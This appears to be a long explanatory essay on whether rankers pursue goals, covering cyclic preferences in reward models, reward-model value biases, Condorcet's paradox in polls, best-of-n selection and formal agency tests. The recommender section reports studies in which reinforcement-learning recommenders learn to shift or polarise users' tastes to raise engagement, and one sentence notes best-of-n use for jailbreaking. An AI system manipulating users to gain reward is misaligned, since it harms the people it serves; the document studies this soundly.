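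Xing looked for cycles in 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of chatbots from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. About 4.2% of the variation in the results was cyclic, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where only random noise produced cycles. Chance alone would produce such a large share less than 1% of the time, though the evidence weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. The cycles are probably real, but a single ranking loses very little of this data. These results compare chatbots overall, however, and cycles could be more common among individual answers.

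### Models that can represent cycles

Some researchers have dropped the single score. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) train a network that takes two answers at once and outputs the probability that a randomly chosen person would prefer the first. Like a pairwise search ranker, it judges each pair separately, so it can represent a cycle. The drawback is that comparing every pair among 100 answers takes 4,950 runs, while a reward model needs only 100.

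Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, get around this with a General Preference Model, which runs once per answer but outputs several numbers instead of one. The simplest version outputs two numbers, which we can draw as an arrow from the centre of a clock. One answer beats another if the second answer's arrow is less than half a turn clockwise from the first's. Arrows pointing at 12, 4 and 8 therefore form a cycle: 12 beats 4, 4 beats 8, and 8 beats 12. If the arrows all have length one, the model gives each of these wins a probability of about 70%. Bradley-Terry scoring is the special case in which the tips of all the arrows lie on one straight line that misses the centre.

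The General Preference Model correctly predicted every comparison in four deliberately cyclic sets, while a Bradley-Terry model got between 50% and 63% right. In one set, honesty took priority over truthfulness, truthfulness over helpfulness, and helpfulness over honesty. A model that gives each response a single score could not do much better than Bradley-Terry, because it can match at most two of the three verdicts in a cycle. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the General Preference Model raised accuracy from 75% to 82% with a small network, but only from 90.6% to 91.9% with a larger one.

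The arrows also have a weakness. On the clock face, no fourth arrow can beat the ones at 12, 4 and 8, even if everyone agrees that a fourth answer is the best. Longer lists of numbers help, but Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, proved that for any fixed length, some cycles still cause the problem. Their model adds an ordinary score to the arrows, which can represent the overall ranking while the arrows represent the cycles.

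### Whether transitivity makes a scorer more of an agent

A developer could train two scorers from the same language model and the same human choices, one with a final layer that outputs a single number and the other with a final layer that outputs a vector. Only the second could produce cyclic preferences. It would be odd if this made the first scorer more of an agent, because the developer changed only the output format.

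The definition of goal pursuit leads to the same conclusion. Suppose a sign error makes a chatbot's training favour the answers that the scorer ranks lowest. Both scorers would keep producing the same outputs. A human judge who cared about the chatbot's quality and heard about the error could reverse her verdicts until someone fixed it.

A scorer has no money and makes no trades, so a dealer can't exploit cycles in its preferences, as he can with the buyer who pays for each swap of ornament boxes. The argument that real agents tend to avoid such exploitation therefore doesn't apply to a scorer on its own. If we attached it to a trading program, the program could lose money by following a cycle, and the owner would then have a reason to care about transitivity.

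Reward models call for caution because they are large networks, and nobody can read through one as they can read a sorting algorithm. A reward model starts as a language model that has learned a good deal about causes and effects, and we can't rule out that it uses some of this knowledge in unexpected ways. But its training does little to encourage scoring answers for their effects, because the labellers make their choices before training starts and no score can change them. Coherent preferences can't show whether it does so anyway, because the last layer guarantees coherence whatever the rest of the network does. It would be more informative to test whether the scores change when the prompt describes what the developer will do with them.

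### Scoring every token in the vocabulary

A reward model's rankings can look a lot like a set of values. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten leading reward models to score answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model scored every token in its vocabulary, about 128,000 or 256,000 depending on the model, which produced a complete ranking of one-token answers from best to worst.

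The models ranked them very differently. Two came from the same developer, but one was built on Google's language model Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its top scores to variants of "love", along with "wonder" and "hope". The Llama-based model put "freedom" first and also gave high scores to "opportunity" and "discovery". The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama-based model gave its lowest mostly to fragments of computer code.

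Christian and colleagues also compared the models' rankings with a human ranking from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. The data included about 1.8 million choices covering more than 7,000 people, objects and ideas. Two reward models typically agreed on the order of about 78% of pairs, while a reward model and the human ranking agreed on about 65%. Chance agreement would be 50%. Five of the ten models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one ranked "Sports bra" first. Visitors to the website ranked "Universe" highest, while the models ranked it 320th on average.

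Some of the differences were disturbing. "Black people" came around 200th in the human ranking but 6,591st on average in the models' rankings. In the Llama-based model's ranking of single tokens, "homosexuals" was near the bottom, among the code fragments. The website's visitors aren't a representative sample, but that could hardly explain gaps this large.

Christian and colleagues suggest an explanation for this ranking other than the prejudice we would suspect in a person: labellers often see identity groups mentioned in offensive answers and reject those answers, so the network learns to give low scores to the mention itself. One of their results supports this. Under the smaller Gemma-based model, "Jews" was among the lowest-scoring short answers they found both for the greatest thing ever and for the worst thing ever. A network that had learned to rate the group as bad should have scored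 the word highly as an answer to the second question. The ranking could still do harm, because a chatbot trained on these scores may learn to avoid mentioning some groups at all.

Asking for the "worst" instead of the "best" did not simply reverse the ranking. Noncommittal answers such as "depends" scored well on both questions, and many tokens scored badly on both. Most of the models separated positive words more sharply than negative ones when the question was positive. With the negative question this pattern reversed on average, though only in five of the ten models.

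A reward model scores a text as an answer to a prompt, and a good answer can name a terrible thing. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) gave reward models pairs of short scenarios, one morally acceptable and one not. A leading model scored the acceptable scenario higher only 39% of the time when the prompt was a generic question, but 99.6% of the time when the prompt spelled out what was wanted. Someone who saw only the first result might have concluded that the model had bad values.

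### Where the biases come from

Some of these biases were already in the language models from which developers built the reward models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, used lists of words that psychologists associate with two broad kinds of value: agency, which covers individual achievement ("success", "skills"), and communion, which covers relationships ("love", "friends"). Across 27 versions of the question that asked for something good, such as the greatest thing ever, reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed across 27 versions that asked for something bad, such as the worst thing ever.

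The language models differed in the same way before any reward-model training. As answers to the positive questions, Llama gave relatively high probabilities to agency words, while Gemma gave them to communion words. This was true even of the versions trained only to predict text.

To check that the language model was the cause, the researchers trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. The gap between the two narrowed early in training and then stopped closing. With more data, about 100,000 human choices, the gap largely disappeared. But it remained for reward models built on a third language model, Qwen, and another team's models still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 choices. That team used a training method designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities, which may explain why the gap lasted.

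Labellers' choices can remove some biases while leaving others. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that leading reward models tended to score sentences that went against stereotypes about race and religion above sentences that fitted them, but did the opposite for gender and profession. These tendencies can cancel out in an overall average, so a model can look neutral when it isn't. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) tried to correct such problems by prompting reward models to adopt a particular group's views, but found this wasn't enough.

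## Opinion polls

An opinion poll ranks options directly from people's answers, whereas a reward model learns from people's choices and then scores new texts without consulting anyone. A polling firm typically asks about a thousand people the same questions, counts their answers and publishes the result. The respondents have goals, unlike anything inside a sorting function, but the poll's ranking may not match any individual respondent's ranking.

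### Approval ratings and pairwise majorities

Suppose a firm polls residents about the empty plot, asking whether they approve of each proposal, and ranks the proposals by the percentage who do. If 62% approve of the park, 55% of the library, 48% of the clinic and 31% of the car park, the proposals rank in that order. A ranking made this way can't contain a cycle, because it follows the numerical order of the percentages. Residents don't have to compare proposals to produce it. The firm could ask four separate groups about one proposal each and still get a coherent ranking of all four.

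The firm can instead ask residents to compare the proposals in pairs, and rank one above another if more people prefer it. This can give a different order from the same opinions. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, discuss an electorate in which 60% rank three options A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. If A is the park, B the library and C the clinic, and everyone approves of their top two, the library gets 100% approval, the park 60% and the clinic 40%, a ranking that no resident holds. But the park beats both the library and the clinic by 60 to 40, so pairwise majorities put the park first and the library second.

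### Condorcet's three voters

Pairwise majorities can also produce a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, discovered this in 1785, and three voters are enough to show it.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Park | Library | Clinic |
| 2 | Library | Clinic | Park |
| 3 | Clinic | Park | Library |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer the park to the library, voters 1 and 2 prefer the library to the clinic, and voters 2 and 3 prefer the clinic to the park. Each of the three voters has a coherent ranking, but the majority's preferences are circular. The labellers' choices used to train a reward model can be circular in the same way.

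If the council votes on two proposals and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes chooses the result. Similarly, the last record in the file came first when we sorted rock, paper and scissors. Approval percentages would hide the problem, because if each voter approves of their top two, every proposal gets two approvals out of three and the published ranking is a three-way tie.

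The economist Kenneth Arrow later proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. With three or more options, any rule that always turns people's rankings into a coherent group ranking must violate at least one of a few modest conditions, such as that no single person dictates the result. *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026) describes Arrow's theorem as a formal generalisation of Condorcet's example.

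### How often majorities cycle

Theorists have often expected cycles to be fairly common. According to *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012), majority preferences cycle one time in 16 if every way of dividing a very large electorate among the six possible rankings of three options is equally likely. Real electorates are less random than that, but for a long time nobody had enough data to say how much less. In *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet's paradox* (2014), Van Deemen reviewed the evidence and called the question unsettled.

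Barbaro and Kurella have since looked at surveys from 253 national elections in 59 countries, with about 1,730 respondents per election. Respondents rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale from dislike to like. The researchers turned each person's ratings into a ranking and then compared the parties or candidates in pairs. A cycle prevented any candidate from beating all the others in only one election, Peru's presidential election of 2011, and it disappeared when the researchers weighted the answers to correct for under-represented groups. They also counted cycles lower down the order and found that five of 8,099 sets of three parties or candidates were cyclic, or 0.06%. A rate of one in 16 would have produced about 500.

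This is strong evidence that coherent voters rarely produce cyclic majorities in national elections. It doesn't show that the voters were coherent, because one person's ratings can't contain a cycle, even if that person's choices between pairs of the same parties would have. Kurrild-Klitgaard (2001), in *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting*, found a majority cycle in a Danish poll that did ask voters to compare possible prime ministers in pairs.

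The main reason cycles are rare seems to be that voters see parties as lying on a line from left to right, and few people rank the middle party last. If nobody does, a cycle among three parties is impossible. Call the parties Left, Middle and Right, and suppose that majorities prefer Left to Middle, Middle to Right, and Right to Left. Any two majorities share at least one voter, so somebody prefers Right to Left and Left to Middle, and therefore ranks Middle last. The same argument rules out a cycle in the other direction.

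Real voters fit this pattern only roughly, but that is usually enough to prevent a cycle. In the Dutch election of 2017, the centre-left party D66 beat the conservative VVD by only 342 respondents to 327, and the VVD beat the green party GroenLinks by 376 to 368. Despite these narrow margins, a slightly different sample could not easily have produced a cycle. Reversing both results would take more people who ranked GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 last, a ranking that only about 5% of respondents had. Most changes that would help reverse one result would have no effect on the other or would strengthen it.

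We should expect less order when the options don't lie on a line. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) covers a more varied collection of rankings, including Formula 1 seasons and rankings of cities. One option beat every other in pairwise comparisons in 86% of cases, but in only 37% of the city-ranking cases. Some of the cases without such a winner probably involve ties instead of cycles, so cycles are probably less common than these figures suggest.

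### How averaging produces coherence

Condorcet showed that voters with coherent preferences can produce an incoherent majority ranking. The reverse case is more relevant here, since people who constantly contradict themselves can still produce a coherent ranking as a group.

Suppose the true order of three options is A, B, C, and a respondent judges each pair correctly with probability p, independently of the other pairs. There are two ways to produce a cycle. The respondent can get A–B and B–C right and A–C wrong, or get A–B and B–C wrong and A–C right. The probability of a cycle is therefore

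p²(1 − p) + (1 − p)²p = p(1 − p)

If p is 0.55, this is 24.75%, barely below the 25% that coin flips would give.

If we poll many such respondents and take the majority verdict on each pair, the same formula applies, with p as the probability that the majority is right. As long as the respondents' mistakes are independent, p grows quickly with the number of respondents. The table uses odd numbers of respondents to avoid ties.

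| Respondents | Chance that the majority is right about a pair | Chance of a cycle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 55% | 24.75% |
| 101 | 84% | 13% |
| 401 | 98% | 2% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.08% |

With about a thousand respondents, roughly one triple in a thousand is cyclic. The respondents' mistakes cancel out, leaving only the slight lean they share, so cycles are rare even though no respondent has become more consistent.

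The effect depends on respondents leaning one way. If p is 0.51, a majority of 1,001 respondents still produces a cycle about 19% of the time, and if p is exactly 0.5, adding respondents doesn't help. *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018) shows that, in a standard model of random voters, coherent voters are also most likely to produce a cycle when an election is close to a three-way tie. *Are Condorcet and minimax voting systems the best?* (2018) points out that a small sample can contain a cycle even when the population it came from has none.

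Respondents can also lean away from the truth. The formula gives the same result for p = 0.45 as for p = 0.55. If everyone has read the same misleading leaflet and is right only 45% of the time, a thousand respondents will almost certainly produce the coherent ranking C, B, A. So the absence of cycles in a large poll is evidence that the respondents lean the same way, but not that they are right or that any of them has a coherent ranking.

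### Unstable respondents and stable publics

Political scientists have argued for decades about how well this describes real polls. Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, studied Americans who had answered the same policy questions up to three times over four years. On a typical question, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by flipping a coin.

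Converse also noticed that people's first answers predicted their third answers as well as their second answers did. If people had been changing their minds gradually, the second answers should have predicted the third better. He concluded that the public contains a hard core whose opinions never change, and that nearly everyone else answers more or less at random. On a question about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing, this model fitted the data almost perfectly, and he estimated that the hard core was less than 20% of the electorate. The model fitted other questions somewhat less well, which he attributed to a small group of people who had really changed their minds.

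If we take his model literally, 13 in 20 implies that 30% of people have fixed opinions and 70% flip coins. Suppose that 200 of the 300 people with fixed opinions in a sample of 1,000 favour a policy. About 350 of the 700 coin-flippers will say they favour it too, which makes 550, or 55%. If the firm polls the same people again, hundreds of them will change sides, but the total will usually stay within three points of 55%.

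Real polls are about as stable as this would suggest. Page and Shapiro (1988), in *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public*, found 1,128 policy questions that American pollsters had asked more than once. On 58% of them, opinion never moved by six percentage points or more, roughly the smallest change they could confidently distinguish from sampling error. Of the 173 questions asked often enough to reveal rapid swings back and forth, only 31 showed any. Page and Shapiro explained the contrast with Converse's findings by arguing that random errors and temporary changes of mind cancel out across respondents.

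Page and Shapiro went further and called the public "rational". They wrote that majority views on different issues typically fit a set of beliefs that one intelligent and reasonably well-informed person could hold, though they admitted that this was hard to demonstrate with numbers. This kind of consistency is also different from transitivity. Most of their questions were only about whether people favoured or opposed a policy, and they acknowledged that the answers provide almost no evidence about whether majority preferences cycle.

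Researchers still disagree about why individual answers change so much. *Decomposing Public Opinion* (Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan, 2018) describes a rival view, which goes back to Christopher Achen in 1975, that people have stable attitudes and survey questions measure them badly. Freeder, Lenz and Turney side more with Converse. Their paper, *Reinterpreting the Evidence on Policy Attitude Stability*, used decades of American and British surveys and found that people have stable views mainly when they know which positions go together ideologically and agree with their party. Stability also varies by topic. Levine, in a commentary on Converse, cites a later study in which very few people changed their opinions about abortion. The coherence of a poll doesn't depend on which explanation is right, because independent errors cancel whether they come from unstable opinions or bad questions.

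The more serious objection is that the errors aren't independent. Zaller and Feldman (1992) argue that most people have no ready-made opinion on the specific questions pollsters ask. They have a mix of partly conflicting considerations, and small changes in the wording or order of the questions can change their answers. Since everyone in a poll usually hears the same wording, it can bias their answers in the same direction, and a bigger sample won't remove that bias. Stable opinions aren't necessarily good ones, either. In experiments by Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012), participants held on to the opinion they had formed from the first account of an issue they came across.

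Althaus argues in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* that polls can disproportionately reflect the opinions of groups that know much more about politics than others. In Converse's model, this could happen, for example, when the answers of people who respond at random cancel out. People with fixed opinions then decide which side is ahead, and they may not be typical of everyone else.

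Coin-flipping can even change the order of the policies. In the example above, two thirds of the people with fixed opinions favoured the policy, but it polled at only 55%. Suppose that 80% of people have a fixed opinion on a more familiar policy, and 60% of those favour it. It will poll at 58% and rank higher, although it is less popular among people with fixed opinions. The ranking is coherent, but it partly measures how familiar the policies are.

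### What a group needs to be an agent

*Three kinds of collective attitudes*, by the philosopher Christian List, distinguishes three things that "the public wants a park" could mean. An aggregate attitude summarizes individual attitudes under some rule, such as majority voting. A common attitude is one that every member holds, knowing that the others hold it too. A corporate attitude belongs to the group itself as an agent. A poll gives only an aggregate attitude. The people in the sample may have nothing in common except that a pollster rang them, and List writes that such a sample "is not a unified agent", so inconsistent attitudes should not be surprising. When the attitudes are consistent, he regards this as a contingent fact about the answers and the rule.

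List and the philosopher Philip Pettit argue that groups can nonetheless be agents. On their account, a group agent has beliefs about its environment, goals for that environment, and a capacity to act on those goals in line with those beliefs. It has these through its members, so they must be organised in some way, such as having a committee or board that settles what the group thinks and people who carry out its decisions. List's examples include companies, courts, cohesive political parties and states. The people who happen to be in Times Square at a given moment are not a group agent.

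A group agent can't just poll its members on every question. Suppose three members of a party committee must decide whether residents want a park, whether the council can afford one, and whether both are true. One member believes both claims, another believes only the first, and the third believes only the second. The committee then accepts each claim by two votes to one, but also denies by two votes to one that both are true. To act sensibly, it has to overrule one of these majorities. It could, for example, accept that both claims are true, although two of its three members deny it. List and Pettit proved that, except in special cases, no procedure can guarantee a consistent and complete set of group views if it settles each question only by what members think about that question.

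List thinks that a group agent needs some coherence. If we can't make sense of what a group does in terms of beliefs and goals, we have no reason to call it an agent, although it can be incoherent in places, as people are. But coherence is only one of several requirements, and a poll can be fully coherent and still have no beliefs and no means of acting.

### A poll and a party that acts on it

A local party that wants to win the next council election might read the poll, conclude that the park is popular, and promise to build it. If canvassers then reported that the promise was losing votes, the party would drop it. The party pursues a goal, because it chooses its promises for their expected effects. It uses the poll as a farmer uses a weather forecast. Althaus draws a related contrast between elections, which produce binding decisions, and polls, which separate what the public prefers from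 anything the public does.

However, a poll's results can change when their effects change, which looks like goal pursuit. Suppose the council has agreed to build whichever option wins, but a clerk has again swapped the work orders, so a win for the park produces a car park. If the residents find out, those who want a park will start saying "car park", and the poll's result will change. A sorting function's output would not change in this way. People can also misreport their preferences to get a better outcome. List mentions voters whose favourite can't win and who back their second choice to keep out something worse.

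But the goals here are the residents' goals. Each resident adjusts their answer to get what they want, and they may want different things. If Condorcet's three voters all answered strategically, the count would change, but the count as a whole would still have no goal. The case is less clear if nearly everyone wants the park and they organise to get it, with meetings, a spokesperson and an agreed way of answering the pollsters. A group like that may well be an agent on List and Pettit's account. It would be an agent because of its organisation, though, and it could be organised the same way if its members' pairwise votes were cyclic and a committee had to settle the matter.

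This makes polls different from the machines. A sorting function has no goals at any level, whatever its programmer wants, but a poll's respondents are agents. Anyone who inferred from a poll's coherent ranking that somebody wanted something would be right. They would be just as right if the ranking were cyclic, though, and they could easily be wrong about who wants what. The approval ranking of library, park, clinic was coherent, but no resident held it. One hypothesis about language models is that their coherent answers also reflect the ranking of a population. If so, the same caution would apply to them.

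## What must be added to a ranker before it pursues a goal

Engineers build sorting functions, search rankers and reward models into larger systems, some of which pursue goals. If we add parts to a ranker one at a time, we can see where goal pursuit begins, even though the ranking is equally coherent at every stage.

### Picking the best of several drafts

On its own, a scorer takes in a text and outputs a number. The simplest addition is a rule that picks the option with the highest score. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n drafts of an answer, a reward model scores them, and the user sees the top one, so the scores now affect what people read.

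*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a language model is equally likely to write a good answer or a bad one. Selecting the best of four drafts raises the chance of a good answer from 50% to 94%, because the user sees the bad answer only if all four drafts are bad, which happens one time in 16.

Researchers measure how far selection has shifted a model's outputs with the KL divergence. For each answer, they divide its new probability by its old one and take the natural logarithm, then average the results using the new probabilities. In the example, the good answer becomes 1.875 times as likely and the bad one an eighth as likely, so the shift is

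15/16 × ln(1.875) + 1/16 × ln(0.125) = 0.46

Beirami and colleagues proved that the shift is at most ln(n) − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 for four drafts. Many earlier papers had stated that the shift always equals this value. The formula is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to write the same draft twice, as with long answers. But when there are only two equally likely answers, the shift never exceeds 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

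Best-of-n also can't produce an answer the language model would never write, or make any answer more than n times as likely as before. Within those limits, whoever supplies the scorer decides which answers it favors. Beirami and colleagues note that people also use it for jailbreaking, which means getting a model to break its safety rules.

Like Ana's program with the builders attached, this system has a disposition to choose but no goal. If a fault in the website showed users the worst draft whenever the system picked the best one, the system would keep picking the best one.

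### Searching over consequences

A chess engine adds predictions to a scorer, which takes in a position and outputs a number for how good it is. A crude scorer just adds up the values of the pieces, with a pawn worth 1 and a queen worth 9.

Suppose one move wins a pawn but lets the opponent take the queen, while a quiet move neither wins nor loses anything. If the engine scored only the position right after each move, it would take the pawn, because 1 is more than 0. With search, it generates the opponent's possible replies from the rules of chess, assumes the opponent will pick the best one, and scores the resulting positions. Taking the pawn now scores −8 and the quiet move scores 0, so the engine plays the quiet move. The scorer is the same, but the engine applies it to the positions it predicts.

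Suppose the board's wiring changes so that the command to move a knight moves a bishop and vice versa. Once a programmer enters this change into the engine's rules, the engine will send the bishop command to move the knight. Best-of-n has nowhere to enter such a change. The engine therefore pursues a goal as defined here, but only on the board. It does nothing to protect its power cable, because its rules don't cover power cables.

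Search doesn't require a coherent scorer either. An engine could compare predicted positions in pairs and settle any cycles with an arbitrary rule. It might play badly, but it would still choose moves for their consequences.

### Google Maps and the tool debate

A system can search over consequences without including the consequences of its own outputs. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a similar point in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, where Eliezer Yudkowsky worked on the dangers of advanced AI. His example was Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it but doesn't drive the car, so the user can ignore it. Karnofsky called such a system a tool, as opposed to an agent, which carries out the best plan it finds. He thought that developers could build very capable AI as a tool, and that the Institute had neglected this possibility.

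Yudkowsky replied that route planning is an unusually easy case. Travel time is close to what drivers care about, and anyone can check a route before following it. A plan for something like curing a disease would have far more consequences than anyone could read through. The machine would have to choose which to report, and choosing well requires knowing what people care about. Building a safe tool could therefore involve many of the same problems as building a safe agent.

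A route planner predicts how long a journey would take if somebody drove a given route. It needn't predict what will happen if it displays that route. If drivers started doing the opposite of what it recommended, a simple planner would still recommend the fastest route. But a planner that chose its wording by predicting how readers would react would be selecting outputs for their effects, even if it never controlled a car. So knowing that a system only gives advice tells us little about whether it pursues a goal.

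### Training a policy against a scorer

Best-of-n has to write and score several drafts for every prompt. Developers can instead train the language model to write high-scoring answers straight away. The trained model is called a policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation. According to Beirami and colleagues, most such methods try to maximise

average score − β × KL divergence from the original model

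A larger β keeps the policy closer to the original model. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(score/β), then rescales the results so they add up to 1. If the only two answers are equally likely at first and score 0 and 1, a β of 0.5 makes the higher-scoring answer 7.4 times as likely as the other, with a probability of 88%.

After training, the policy still takes a prompt and returns an answer, but the scorer is no longer needed and can be switched off. This makes it less clear where any goal is. Kenton and colleagues compare the case to a thermostat. If somebody changed the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would behave as before, so on their account it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent.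 Likewise, they count the training process as an agent, but generally not the finished policy. A policy that can read about its situation may be an exception, because it could respond to information about a change without being retrained.

### Recommenders that learn from their users

Recommenders are often trained continually. A recommender takes a record of what a user has seen and clicked on and outputs a list of posts or videos. These lists affect what users do, and their behavior becomes training data for the next version. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes this loop.

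A feedback loop alone doesn't make a ranker pursue a goal. Suppose a fault displays every list upside down. A simple recommender predicts how likely the user is to click on each item, without considering its position, and sorts by the predictions. The items it ranks last appear first and get most of the clicks, so retraining moves them to the top of its ranking, which the fault displays at the bottom, where few people see them. The recommender reacts to the effects of its lists but never works around the fault. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning is rewarded for the clicks that follow its choices, so it could learn to rank the best items last.

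Such a recommender can also gain by changing its users. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) describes two ways this can happen. Inflammatory posts may attract people with extreme views and drive moderates away, which looks like an improvement in performance. Or the posts may change a given user's interests. For example, people who have seen a fake news story find it more believable afterwards.

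Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, studied the second possibility with simulated users. Each user's taste was a direction on a circle, initially near 130 degrees, and drifted towards tastes the user expected the recommender to satisfy. A recommender could get more engagement from users in some parts of the circle because they chose more predictably there. A myopic recommender maximised engagement at each step, while another used reinforcement learning to maximise total engagement. The researchers also scored the chosen items by users' initial tastes and by the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations.

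| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial tastes | Value by tastes under random recommendations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Reinforcement learning produced the most engagement, but with items that were worth nothing by the users' original tastes. Penalizing shifts away from the two comparison tastes fixed this but reduced engagement by about 30%, which a company that sells advertising might not accept.

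Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded, so the experiment shows that a recommender can learn to manipulate users but not how often real ones do. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) reports a similar result for political posts. Its simulated users could become more polarised by what they saw, and the recommender learned to exploit this for reward. Manipulation can arise without anyone intending it, but *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) points out that someone could also build a recommender to influence users on purpose.

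The evidence from real users is mixed. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* compared tweets chosen by an engagement-based algorithm with a timeline that showed the newest first. After reading the algorithm's choices, users felt worse about their political opponents. But the paper also cites an experiment on Facebook and Instagram which found that the ranking algorithms had no significant effect on such feelings over periods of up to three months. Neither result shows whether an algorithm selected posts because of how they would change people, since it could pick divisive posts just because people already click on them.

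One proposed remedy is to reward the recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for real clicks. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually fit such a model to past clicks, which already reflect how recommendations changed people. If people began to react differently to recommendations, the fitted model would change, and so would the recommender's policy. On their account, this means the recommender would still be influencing users in a goal-directed way.

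### Formal tests of agency

Kenton and colleagues' test requires an experiment that changes what a system's outputs do. Other researchers have followed the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may treat something as having goals when doing so helps us predict it.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) proved in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that every system can be interpreted as acting optimally given some goal and some beliefs, though the interpretation may be trivial. A useful test must therefore check whether a goal explains the behaviour better than the alternatives do.

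In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compare two ways of describing a system. A device description lists how the system reacts to its immediate surroundings, while an agent description gives a goal and assumes that the system mostly acts to reach it. Starting from even odds, they use Bayes' rule to judge which better explains an object's path through a small maze containing four coloured balloons. When the object went round in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device description by more than 100 million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favoured the agent description by over 900 to one. The odds also favoured the agent description when the object took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away.

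MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the choice between two descriptions with a score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG. To calculate it for a single decision, we pick an outcome that the system might care about and a utility function U over that outcome. We then predict that the system, given information s, will choose option d with probability

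P(d | s) = e^(β × E[U | d, s]) / Σ e^(β × E[U | d′, s])

Here E[U | d, s] is the average utility of choosing d, and the sum runs over all the options d′. The number β says how reliably the system picks better options. At 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always choosing the best. If there are n options, then

MEG = the highest average, over all values of β, of ln P(d | s) − ln(1/n)

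where the average covers the system's actual choices. MEG is therefore the improvement in prediction over random guessing. If we don't know the goal, we also try every utility function over the outcome and keep the highest result.

In one example, a mouse sees cheese on the left or the right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that choice a probability of 80%, for an average log probability of −0.50. Guessing would get −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69. A system that can't affect the outcome always scores zero.

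Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, ask how much more likely a policy is to come from choosing a random goal and pursuing it well than from choosing a policy at random. They trained classifiers to estimate this in small artificial environments, where the most informative feature was whether the policy stayed put. They also fine-tuned copies of the language model LLaMA-2-7B on maths problems, giving some copies feedback on every token and others on just one. A classifier could tell the copies apart from their internal activity, even when they had trained on a different set of problems. This is some evidence that a network's activity reflects how it was trained, but sparse feedback is linked to having a goal only by analogy.

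### Where the tests disagree

The tests classify even simple systems differently. A thermostat fails Kenton and colleagues' test, but Orseau and colleagues treat it as borderline, because "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the room near this temperature" are about equally simple descriptions. One part of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, picks moves without search. Orseau and colleagues say this part strongly invites an agent description, because "it wants to win" is much shorter than a list of its weights. Kenton and colleagues would generally not count a policy as an agent after its training ends.

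Ana's program is the clearest example of the conflict. Suppose it ranks the park above the library and the library above the car park, and the builders build whichever of two proposals it prints. A utility function over what gets built predicts every choice, so the program gets the maximum MEG of 0.69. If its verdicts formed a cycle and each pair came up equally often, no such function would predict its choices better than guessing, and its MEG would be zero. On this measure, coherence does count as evidence of a goal, as long as the program's outputs affect something.

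If the clerk mixes up the work orders, so that the builders build the other proposal, the program still scores 0.69, because a utility function that puts the car park first now fits perfectly. MEG now assigns the opposite goal to the program, though the program hasn't changed. By Kenton and colleagues' test, the program never had a goal, which is the more sensible answer.

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge the underlying weakness that MEG covers only the conditions under which somebody observed the behaviour, and they suggest applying it to experimentally changed conditions as well. They also fairly object that the rival test requires the researcher to label some variables as "mechanisms", and that the same mouse can count as an agent or not depending on the labels.

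### The four rankers compared

The table applies Kenton and colleagues' test to the rankers on their own, without retraining. The last column covers a case in which ranking an option first suddenly has the opposite of its usual effect, and anyone involved who can learn of the change does so.

| Ranker | Source of transitivity | Extent of completeness | Who uses the ranking | If the effects are reversed |
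| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting function | A comparator that compares numbers or something similarly ordered | All records in the list | The program that called the sort | Same order |
| Search ranker with fixed scores | One score per document | All documents in one index, for one query | People searching | Same order |
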